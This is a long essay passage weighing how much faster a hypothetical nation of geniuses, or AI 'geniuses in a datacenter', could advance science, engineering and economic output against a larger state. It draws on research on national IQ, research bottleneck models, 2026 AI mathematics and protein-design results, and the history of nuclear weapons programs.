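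Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of 'fundamentally flawed' database* reports that Sear has found 174 studies that use the figures and has so far persuaded journals to retract two. Jelte Wicherts, a statistician who criticized the database in 2010, says that later versions fixed some problems but kept many of the basic ones. Jones defends the data, arguing that Lynn usually had more than one representative study for each country and took the middle score, and that the results agree with international school tests. Russell Warne (2022) takes a more limited view, pointing out that an average score describes how people currently perform and that the national figures can't by themselves explain why countries differ.

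The errors could distort Jones's 6% in either direction. If the scores for poor countries are too low, the real gap in ability is smaller than it looks, and each point goes with even more income. But if Lynn chose samples that fitted an expectation about which countries would do badly, part of the link between scores and income comes from that choice. The 6% is too uncertain to show how much an extra point of ability would change income.

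### What school tests add

Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) avoid Lynn's figures by using international tests of mathematics and science. *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* combines results from twelve sets of tests held between 1964 and 2003 and compares them with economic growth in 50 countries from 1960 to 2000. Average growth in income per head ranged from 1.4% a year in sub-Saharan Africa to 4.5% in East Asia. After an adjustment for how rich each region was in 1960, test scores accounted for almost all the differences in growth between regions. Years of schooling added nothing to the explanation, which suggests that what children learn matters more than how many years they spend in school.

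A near-perfect fit among a handful of regions is weaker evidence than it sounds, so Hanushek and Woessmann also tried three ways of separating cause from coincidence. First, they looked at the differences in scores that came from how countries organize their schools, which are less likely to be a result of recent growth. Second, they compared immigrants to the United States who came from the same country but had gone to school either there or in America. The quality of the home country's schools strongly affected the earnings of those who had studied there, which is hard to explain by a shared culture. Third, they found that countries whose scores improved over time also tended to see their growth speed up.

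The methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some evidence of causation. But Hanushek and Woessmann say that it is virtually impossible to prove causation convincingly with so few countries. The tests also measured students, most of whom had not started work during much of the period. Their evidence that a population's skills make it richer is still better than Jones's, but skills learned at school are not the same as the reasoning ability that defines the geniuses.

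Hanushek and Woessmann also looked separately at the share of students with basic skills and the share of very high performers. They found that both were associated with faster economic growth, and that each had a larger effect when the other was higher. High performers made a bigger difference in poorer countries, which can grow by copying existing technology, than in rich countries, which have to invent new technology.

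That last result is encouraging for geniuses who start with nothing, because they could copy the whole world's technology. It is less encouraging for their chances of dominance, because they would have to get ahead of the existing state, and rich countries already at the frontier gain less from having more high performers.

Growth also takes time. At 4.5% a year, income per head in East Asia grew almost sixfold in 40 years. Although this was one of the fastest rises in history, an existing state that felt threatened would have had four decades to respond.

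### Scientists lost and gained

Any comparison between countries can mislead because countries differ in many ways. Better evidence of cause comes from events that suddenly add or remove able people for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' performance.

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from universities. About ten years later, Allied bombs destroyed many of the buildings where the remaining scientists worked. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), by the economist Fabian Waldinger, compares science departments in Germany and Austria that lost many people or buildings with those that lost few. Waldinger found that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's research output by about 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Losing star scientists did the most damage. The departments recovered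 from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals lasted for decades.

This is some of the best evidence that able people matter more to research than the equipment around them. But the departments recovered from the bombing only because someone paid for new laboratories and there were builders, suppliers and a functioning state to provide them. Waldinger's comparison shows what happens when a university loses a tenth of its buildings, whereas a nation starting on bare ground has no buildings and no economy to provide them.

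Many of the dismissed chemists went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. The émigrés did this mainly by attracting new researchers to their fields, and did little to raise the output of inventors already working there. A fairly small number of very able people had a large effect, but they had it through American colleagues, companies and universities. The nation of geniuses would have plenty of colleagues but would at first lack the companies and universities.

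The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America had quite different results. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred moved to the United States, many with deep knowledge of subjects that American mathematicians had barely explored. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared Americans who worked on the same topics as the newcomers with those who worked on other topics. Those in direct competition published less, were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more often moved to a lower-ranked university or stopped publishing. The newcomers' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and there was no sign that total output grew much.

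A likely reason is that the number of university posts and the space in good journals hardly changed, so the Soviet mathematicians took places that would otherwise have gone to Americans. They were extremely able and brought new ideas, but American mathematics as a whole barely grew. Chemistry had more room to grow because companies could hire people to follow up a promising discovery. A nation of geniuses could create as many professorships and journals as it liked, but it would face the same problem wherever something else was scarce.

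### Beyond the measured range

All these studies compare existing people and countries, and a nation of geniuses would be far outside their range. In the Asian data that Jones uses, the highest national average is a little under 110. The Swedish army's cognitive test puts the top 4% of men into a single category, so it would not distinguish geniuses from the others in that category. The studies of scientists follow small groups who joined or left institutions that ordinary people had built and continued to run.

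The measured relationships between average IQ and output per head give very different results when extended to a country with an average IQ of 160. If output per head is 1% higher for each IQ point, that country would produce about 1.8 times as much per head as a country with an average of 100. At 6% per point, it would produce about 33 times as much. A country of 50 million geniuses would need to produce seven times as much per head to match the total output of a state of 350 million, so the first figure is far too low and the second is far more than enough. Both figures are illustrations, not forecasts. If the other country were as rich as the United States, the 33-fold lead would mean an average income of more than $2 million a year.

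The relationship might also not stay linear at very high ability. In the O-ring example, raising each worker's reliability from 99% to 99.9% made the factory about two and a half times as productive. A further rise to 99.99% would add only about 9%, because nearly all the products already work. To benefit much from such careful workers, the country would have to make something far more complicated. If a product took 10,000 steps instead of 100, workers with 99.9% reliability would almost never finish a working one, while workers with 99.99% reliability would succeed in more than a third of their attempts. Very high ability would then help mainly in projects that existing countries can hardly attempt, so its value depends on whether such projects exist and whether they yield anything that helps to win a war.

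## How much faster would its science and engineering advance?

Research needs more than clever people. Amodei proposes treating intelligence as economists treat land or labor, by asking how much more a team achieves when it has more intelligence and everything else stays the same. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence. Another genius adds little to a laboratory that is waiting for its cells to grow, just as another pilot adds little to an air force that is short of planes.

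Amodei names five things that limit what intelligence can do. One is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells, animals and materials take time that faster thinking can't shorten, and many must be done in sequence because each builds on the last result. A project that needs six two-month experiments in a row takes at least a year, however fast the researchers think. Another limit is a lack of data. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, and superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

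Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days. Human constraints, such as laws and habits, slow clinical trials and have held back technologies such as supersonic flight. A nation of geniuses would write its own laws, so these constraints might slow it less than they slow existing countries. The laws of physics would still limit it. Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy for every bit it erases.

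Amodei expects biology to advance about ten times as fast, rather than a hundred times, mainly because of experiments. He is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very skeptical of a hundred years in one, although both mean going at least a hundred times as fast. This is because he expects a delay that no amount of ability can remove, while researchers build equipment and repeat experiments a certain number of times. After the delay, many projects could finish together.

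### Research as many tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts numbers on this idea. (He is not the Garett Jones who studies national IQ.) He treats research as a large number of tasks, such as framing a question, writing code, collecting data and running tests. People can do all of them and machines can do some. Machines here include microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output on every task:

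progress ∝ [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is the output on task j, and θ sets how strong the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so excellent work on one task makes up for poor work on another. At θ = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and one output rises to a million. The ordinary average rises to about half a million, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2. As θ falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest output.

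A research team has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in whatever way brings the fastest progress. If s is the share it spends on machines, and the machines become λ times as productive, progress speeds up by a factor of

η = [1 − s(1 − λ^(−b))]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

In the United States and other rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on labor, so Jones mostly uses s = 1/3. With θ = −1, b is 1/2. If the machines become infinitely productive, λ^(−b) falls to zero and the formula gives (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25. The rate of progress would therefore little more than double, because people would still have to do the other tasks. Most of this gain comes from the first tenfold increase in the machines' productivity, which speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. A hundredfold increase raises that factor to 2.0.

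Even a 2.25-fold speedup is too high for AI alone, because better AI doesn't make equipment such as centrifuges run faster. If AI covers half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, progress becomes only 1.44 times as fast. That would still make a large difference over a long period. If economic growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times. It would matter much less in a contest between two countries, because the faster-growing one would gain only 17% on the other in 20 years.

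AI can speed up progress far more by taking over tasks that people do now. If people keep only a fraction ρ of their present tasks, and machines are infinitely good at everything else, progress speeds up by a factor of [ρ(1 − s)]^(−1/b). That factor is 4 when machines take over 25% of the human tasks and 225 when they take over 90%. Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks to make a tenfold speed-up possible, however brilliant it was. Millions of geniuses in a datacenter would therefore fall short of a tenfold speed-up if most research tasks needed someone in a laboratory.

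The figures of 4 and 225 hold only if every machine, including the microscopes, becomes infinitely productive. If half of the machine spending goes on equipment whose productivity does not change, the same calculation gives 2.25 instead of 4 and about 18 instead of 225.

### Geniuses who still have to wait

A nation of human geniuses has the opposite problem, because its people can do all the human tasks in research, including the manual ones, but their equipment and experiments are no better than anyone else's. Jones doesn't work through this case, but his equations cover it. If ability at all the human tasks is unlimited and experiments don't change, progress speeds up by a factor of s^(−1/b). With a third of spending on machines and θ = −1, that factor is 9.

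Unlimited ability is a generous assumption. Geniuses ten times as productive as ordinary researchers at the human tasks would speed up progress by a factor of about 3.4. If they were a hundred times as productive, the factor would be about 6. They might be only slightly better than the existing state's best laboratories, and most of their lead would come from having equally good people everywhere else.

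The 9 is also the product of two separate gains. Progress triples because human tasks no longer cause delays. It triples again because the team hardly needs to pay for researchers' time, so it can spend its whole budget on experiments and run three times as many. The second gain disappears if more money doesn't bring results sooner. A trial that follows patients for a year takes a year on any budget. If experiments account for a third of a project's time and can't be sped up, perfect researchers finish the project only three times as fast.

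The limit also varies widely between fields. At θ = −1 it is 1/s², where s is the share of a field's spending that goes to equipment. A field that spends 5% on equipment could therefore speed up as much as 400 times, but one that spends 80% could speed up only about 1.6 times. These shares are illustrations, but the results fit Jones's expectation of huge gains in pure mathematics and software and modest ones in particle physics and drug development.

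In this model, what a nation starts with can matter more than its ability. When θ is zero or below, there is no progress if output on any essential task is zero. Geniuses who started without equipment would learn nothing new about cells until they had a microscope. Population size also matters, because progress is at first proportional to the research budget. If 50 million geniuses face a state of 350 million people with the same research spending per person, the state has seven times the budget. The geniuses would then be slightly ahead with a ninefold speed-up, but well behind with a threefold one.

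### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these results depend on θ. Jones takes its value from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It seemed to be below zero in every field and was about −1 in the median one. A team's results therefore depend more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

The two economists compared teams of different people and did not look at what happens when machines improve. Jones thinks the same principles apply, but the bottleneck between thinking and equipment may be tighter than the one between colleagues. Colleagues can partly cover for one another, as when a good chemist corrects a weaker one's mistakes, but nobody can stand in for a particle accelerator. On the other hand, people far abler than any in those teams might find ways to rely less on the accelerator. The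 estimates come from ordinary science, so they can't show how often this would happen.

Jones also points to machines that already far outperform people. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics has not sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not by itself made drug design much faster. These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but each machine improved only a narrow set of tasks, whereas the geniuses would be better at all the human tasks at once.

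The table shows how much depends on θ. The four figures for machines in the middle column are from Jones, and the rest come from applying the same formulas to other cases.

| Where ability becomes unlimited (a third of spending on machines) | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing machine tasks | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| Half of the machine tasks | 1.7 times | 1.44 times | 1.2 times |
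| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 8 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 3,375 times | 225 times | 15 times |
| All human tasks, with experiments unchanged | 27 times | 9 times | 3 times |

The geniuses' science and engineering could therefore plausibly advance 3 to 27 times as fast, a range too wide to predict who would win a contest with a larger country. This is also only the initial speedup. Discoveries may get harder to make as people use up the easy ones, and Jones cites evidence of this for the economy as a whole and for computer chips. If so, a nation that advanced nine times as fast would also reach the hard discoveries nine times as soon.

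### Finding a way around experiments

Amodei makes the good point that clever people would change the experiments, contrary to the assumption that these stay the same. They could learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, choose experiments that reveal more, or invent better instruments. In Jones's model, once human tasks are no longer a bottleneck, progress is proportional to how much each experiment yields, so geniuses who needed half as many experiments would advance 18 times as fast instead of 9.

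Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year that opens up many others, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks they depend heavily on talent, because a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Many could also have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

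Part of the delay in understanding CRISPR came from a lack of data rather than a lack of insight. Researchers worked out what it was for in the mid-2000s, when they noticed that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses. They could notice this only because other laboratories had sequenced those viruses. Geniuses in 1990 would probably have found the answer sooner than we did, but they would have needed to do a lot of sequencing first. Repeated success is also ambiguous evidence of talent, since scientists who make one great discovery find it easier to get money and good students for the next.

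Medical trials show more clearly how a better idea can save time. According to Amodei, much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. Detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many patients, so researchers who designed much better drugs would also finish testing them sooner. Still, the first mRNA COVID vaccines took nine months to win approval, which is very fast for medicine but a long time for a country already under attack.

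### Proofs and proteins in 2026

Mathematics comes closest to research without experiments, and AI transformed it in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked on it with the AI model Claude for about six weeks. Alpöge steered the search at first, but Claude had far surpassed him by the end. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that just a week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* lists it among hundreds of long-standing problems that AI solved within about three months.

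Another of these was the invariant subspace problem, which is whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted a draft about an easier version of the problem on September 27. Claude read it on November 5 and by November 14 had proved, in five pages, that the answer is no.

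Neither proof required waiting on a physical process. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check every step, and specialists confirmed it the day after Alpöge announced it. Anthropic published the invariant subspace proof on December 2. Four days later, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reported that three separate proof-checking programs had accepted it. People may now be the slowest part of the process, since Alpöge does not yet understand all of the Riemann proof. Geniuses would presumably have less trouble following one another's work.

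Laboratory work in the same month went differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes an attempt to design small proteins that attach to five chosen targets, some involved in cancer or immune disease. The general-purpose model GPT-6.2 wrote code to design the proteins' shapes. Specialized biology models then proposed amino acid chains that would fold into those shapes and helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's research partner Onava made and tested 322 candidates.

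Only 35 of the 322 designed proteins (10.9%) attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for three others, and one for the last. The model did much better when it started from an antibody (a protein the immune system uses to recognize invaders) that already worked, with 128 of 182 redesigned versions still attaching.

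An 11% success rate means about eight failures for every success, but these add expense and little delay because a laboratory can test hundreds of proteins side by side. The rate is also a poor measure of intelligence, since it depends on how strictly researchers select candidates beforehand. Studying the successful proteins is harder. Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI* that a protein can attach to its target without changing what the target does, so researchers still have to find out how selective and stable it is and what effects it has in living things. Computer tests can't replace much of this work yet. In an account of earlier work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI wrote that such tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

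The contrast fits Jones's model, but it isn't a clean test, because AI may be worse at biology than at mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects. The geniuses, by definition, match the best living biologists too, so they have no such gap. Only slow experiments would hold them back, so AI's laboratory record may understate their prospects.

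### Choosing experiments well

AI research also involves experiments, such as training a small model in a new way and measuring its performance. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI chooses such experiments. They set eight open-ended research problems for 20 AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. The participants decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate AI model wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip.

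The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, meaning it needed a little under half the computing time to reach the same result. With only eight problems, the uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of accelerating.

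Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking at length while its experiments ran. It began to predict results, listed reasons for stopping a run early and read more widely. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is also consistent with no improvement. This comes close to measuring the marginal return to thinking directly, and it suggests a useful but fairly small gain.

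There is also a limit to how accurately anyone could predict an experiment's result, because running the same experiment twice gives slightly different scores. Even a perfect forecaster would make errors about a third as large as those of a naive guess that the next score will equal the last one. When models forecast the results of experiments, their errors had fallen about halfway from the naive guess's level to this minimum.

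These problems suited clever researchers unusually well. Scoring a result typically took less than ten minutes, while an experiment on mice can take months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, as it usually is in real research, efficiency fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to be sure. The models were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

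Amodei's argument depends most on inventing new methods, and the results provide little evidence about that. A separate AI model checked 540 of the models' official solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent a method. Geniuses who only matched the ablest people would probably choose experiments about as well as these experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The existing state's best laboratories would then be just as efficient as the geniuses.

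### When one project needs many fields

Engineering adds another set of bottlenecks, because most machines depend on several fields at once. Jones calls this a double bottleneck. Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back whatever needs all of them. Suppose a drone depends equally on software, motors, batteries, sensors and explosives, and the geniuses improve the software 400 times as fast as the existing state does and the other four twice as fast. If the harmonic mean applies here too, the drone as a whole improves only about 2.5 times as fast. A program for breaking into the enemy's computers is nearly all software, so it would escape most of this slowdown.

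## Can very able people supply every skill a modern state needs?

A country can't have everyone working on research and weapons, because somebody has to grow the food, drive the trucks and collect the garbage. In Bryan Caplan's Econlib post, the geniuses, called Brains, do all these jobs themselves until they meet a less able society, the Brawns. Once Brawns take over the menial jobs, more Brains can do work that needs their ability, and total production rises.

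This holds even though the Brains are better at everything. In Caplan's example, a Brain can write 5 programs or grow 10 bushels of wheat in a day, while a Brawn can write a tenth of a program or grow 5 bushels. If one Brain switches from farming to programming and three Brawns switch from programming to farming, the two societies together gain 4.7 programs and 5 bushels a day. Economists attribute this gain to comparative advantage, which a producer has in a good when they give up less of other goods to make it than other producers would.

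In a second example, a genius can produce 10 designs or 4 tonnes of food in a year, and an ordinary person can produce 1 design or 2 tonnes. To grow a tonne of food, a genius gives up 2.5 designs and an ordinary person gives up half a design, so both gain from trading at any rate between those two. Without trade, a genius who wants 4 tonnes must farm all year. At one design per tonne, the genius can instead make 10 designs, trade 4 for the food and keep 6. An ordinary person who wants 1 tonne can grow 2 and trade the second for a design, rather than spend those six months producing only half a design.

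If the existing state is much larger than the nation of geniuses, the exchange rate will probably settle near half a design per tonne. The state will still make some of its own designs, giving up 2 tonnes for each, so it won't trade more than that for one. At that rate the genius keeps 8 designs, and the ordinary person gains almost nothing. The small country therefore gets most of the benefit, but this also makes it vulnerable, because the state would lose little by refusing to trade, while many of the geniuses would have to go back to farming.

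One of Caplan's readers pointed out that comparative advantage assumes voluntary trade, but people can also take things by force. Another noted that some exchanges require immigration, since services such as haircuts can't be imported. A third thought that if the Brains admitted enough Brawns to do such work, the newcomers might vote to redistribute the Brains' income.

### A country that does everything itself

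Without trade or immigration, the geniuses have to do all their own routine work. Suppose this work takes 95% of an ordinary state's labor, which leaves 5% for research. If geniuses do it 1.5 times as fast, it takes 63% of their labor and leaves 37%. A fairly small improvement at ordinary jobs therefore makes the share available for research more than seven times as large. The figure of 1.5 is a guess. Brilliant truck drivers still have to obey the speed limit, but a country full of them might organize its deliveries much better.

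The table shows the same calculation for other speeds. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone works and that both countries have the same equipment per person. On the same basis, an existing state of 340 million has 17 million people free for research.

| Geniuses' speed at routine work | Share free for research | Out of 10 million | Out of 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary people | 5% | 0.5 million | 2.5 million |
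| 1.5 times | 37% | 3.7 million | 18.3 million |
| 2 times | 53% | 5.3 million | 26.3 million |
| 3 times | 68% | 6.8 million | 34.2 million |

At 1.5 times, a nation of 10 million would have 3.7 million researchers, each of whom would have to do the work of 4.6 of the state's researchers to keep up. That is plausible in mathematics but much less plausible in work that depends on slow experiments. A nation of 50 million would have slightly more researchers than the state, and they would be better.

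The state can also add researchers more easily in an emergency. It could double its 17 million researchers by giving up about 5% of its routine work. The 10 million geniuses would have to give up well over half of their routine work to double their 3.7 million, and would soon run short of food.

A small country is also at a disadvantage because some specialties need about the same number of people however large the country is. MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that in the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 good designers of nuclear weapons, and never more than 80. Any nation of geniuses could spare 50 people for one specialty, but a modern state has many. If it needed 20,000 specialties with 50 people in each, they would occupy a million people, which is 6% of the existing state's 17 million but 27% of the smaller nation's 3.7 million.

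### Skills that nobody has written down

Even very able people can't learn these jobs from books alone. MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't fully put into words. They compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. According to MacKenzie, a new weapons designer who already knows the relevant physics needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One experienced designer tried to write a secret textbook on the subject but couldn't.

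Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, came about as close to being a community of geniuses as any real place has. Its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought in 1942 that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans provided for 38 scientists and assistants, plus five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised a colleague not to join because the design would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

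Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but the physicists had also badly underestimated the practical work. They expected the military to supply a gun that would fire two pieces of uranium together. No existing gun was both fast enough and small enough to fit in a bomber, so they had to design one. They hired an entomologist and other biologists who were good at handling tiny samples. The mathematician John von Neumann drew up the basic design of the explosives that would squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides, but other people had to learn to mold explosives without cracks or bubbles.

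Los Alamos therefore shows that a group of geniuses needs many skills besides its own. It also shows that such a group can acquire them quickly, since the laboratory finished its work in a little over two years. But the laboratory could recruit from a large industrial country, where machinists, chemists and entomologists had already spent years learning their work. A nation of geniuses could do the same only if some of its people had chosen those careers.

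The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb from documents. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram. The project had Stalin's full support and some of Europe's best physicists, yet it took four years, slightly longer than the original. Its scientific leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people at the design center, and ended up needing many times that number. He later said his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. But the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war, so the lack of tacit knowledge explains only part of the four years.

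The early failures at Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in 1952, are harder to blame on a lack of industry. Its staff could read the reports from Los Alamos and rely on the same factories. Their first two bombs still failed, and one exploded so weakly that the tower it stood on survived. But Livermore had tried a new kind of uranium fuel, so inexperience may not have been the only cause.

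There is also good evidence that able people can recreate this knowledge on their own. MacKenzie acknowledges that other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have worked, although most of their designers had little contact with anyone who had built a bomb. France took about five years and China about nine. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, designed one using only unclassified information. However, they didn't have to build it, and building the bomb caused most of the trouble at Los Alamos.

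Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons program slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on, but probably won't stop it. He adds that equipment can replace some of this knowledge. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Geniuses who could import such machines would have much less to learn, so an embargo would deprive them of skills as well as equipment.

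### Does technology need a large population?

Some researchers think that technology depends more on how many people share ideas than on how clever they are. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) argue that people in a society work like neurons in a brain, and that new ideas come mostly from luck, small improvements and combining things that other people already know. At least 22 people had invented similar light bulbs before Edison and Swan. Darwin and Wallace, who both discovered natural selection, had read some of the same books, and both had traveled widely among islands.

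Simultaneous discoveries suggest that someone else would have made most great discoveries if the famous discoverer hadn't. They are weaker evidence that ability doesn't matter, because the people who made them were usually all very able. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Joseph Henrich*, Henrich accepts that individuals differ in ability and says Einstein was special, but he adds that Einstein's reading group had discussed the main ideas behind special relativity and that his job at the patent office involved devices for synchronizing clocks.

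Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, quoted in a review in the newsletter Living Ideas, includes a thought experiment about two populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up with a certain invention in a lifetime, and each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance. A Genius has one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention learns it from that friend half the time. Only 18% of the Geniuses end up with the invention, compared with 99.9% of the Butterflies.

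Collins points out in *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* that this result depends on the numbers Henrich chose. If each Genius has two friends, the same calculation gives 48%. With three friends it gives about 81%, and with ten the Geniuses do as well as the Butterflies. The example shows that isolated geniuses waste most of their discoveries. But a nation of geniuses would have schools, journals and the internet, so there is no reason to assume its people would have fewer friends than anyone else.

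An earlier model by Henrich deals with population size directly. Everyone in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Most people fall short, but a few do better, and a larger population is more likely to include someone who does. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill declines if the population is too small. When α is 14β, for example, a society needs about 675,000 people to maintain its skills.

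Henrich meant the model to show that population matters, but ability also matters a great deal in it. If people learn more accurately and α falls to 7β, about 600 people are enough. A state of 340 million has 34 times as many people as a nation of 10 million, but this adds only about 3.5β to the change in skill. Geniuses would cancel that advantage if they lost 3.5β less skill than ordinary people when learning from one another. We don't know whether they would, because nobody has measured α or β for a modern economy.

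Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports two objections, that the effect of population may depend on assuming an unusual distribution of skills and that it may depend on assuming people reliably copy the best person available. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population matters much less in such models under a different definition of complexity.

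Evidence from real societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger groups had more tools and more complex ones. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes. The planes flew farther over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four, which may have given them too much to remember. The same paper cites a review that disputes the Tasmanian case because Tasmanians went on making canoes, clothes and stone tools.

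Even if population matters, it may make only a small difference between two modern countries. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population. If that held for countries, a state of 340 million would be only about 22% more complex than a nation of 10 million. This estimate is rough because most of the evidence on tools comes from far smaller societies.

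Communication may be more important. The science writer Matt Ridley, whom Caplan criticizes in Econlib (2012), thinks what counts is how well people communicate, and that "stupid people are just as important as clever ones". Caplan finds the second claim absurd. He replies that both numbers and communication matter, since neither two people on Skype nor a trillion people in solitary confinement would invent much. Ridley answered that 10,000 people are much better than 5,000, but doubted that a billion are much better than 500 million. He also noted that Britain had less than half France's population when Britain's industrial revolution began.

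Ridley's other examples, including Athens, Genoa, Holland and Singapore, suggest that a small country can lead the world. One of Caplan's readers replied that such places attract talented people from a much larger area, buy their food from others and sell to foreign customers. The examples are therefore encouraging for a nation of geniuses that can trade, but they offer little evidence about one that can't.

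### Able teams and mixed teams

In the O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, one mistake can ruin a whole product, so teams whose members are all very able have an advantage. Kremer showed why the best workers tend to end up together. Suppose a product needs two workers and its value equals their reliabilities multiplied together. Two workers with a reliability of 0.9 and two with 0.5 can form matched pairs, which produce 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, or mixed pairs, which produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Matched pairs always produce more in this model, because a² + b² is greater than 2ab whenever the two reliabilities, a and b, differ.

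A nation of geniuses would have such teams everywhere, but an existing state can also bring its best people together, as the United States did at Los Alamos. If IQ follows a bell curve, a state of 340 million has about 11,000 people with an IQ of 160 or more, enough for 110 teams of 100. If the geniuses were also at that level, their 3.7 million researchers could form 37,000 teams. The state might match them on a few decisive projects but would fall behind if the contest required thousands of difficult projects at once.

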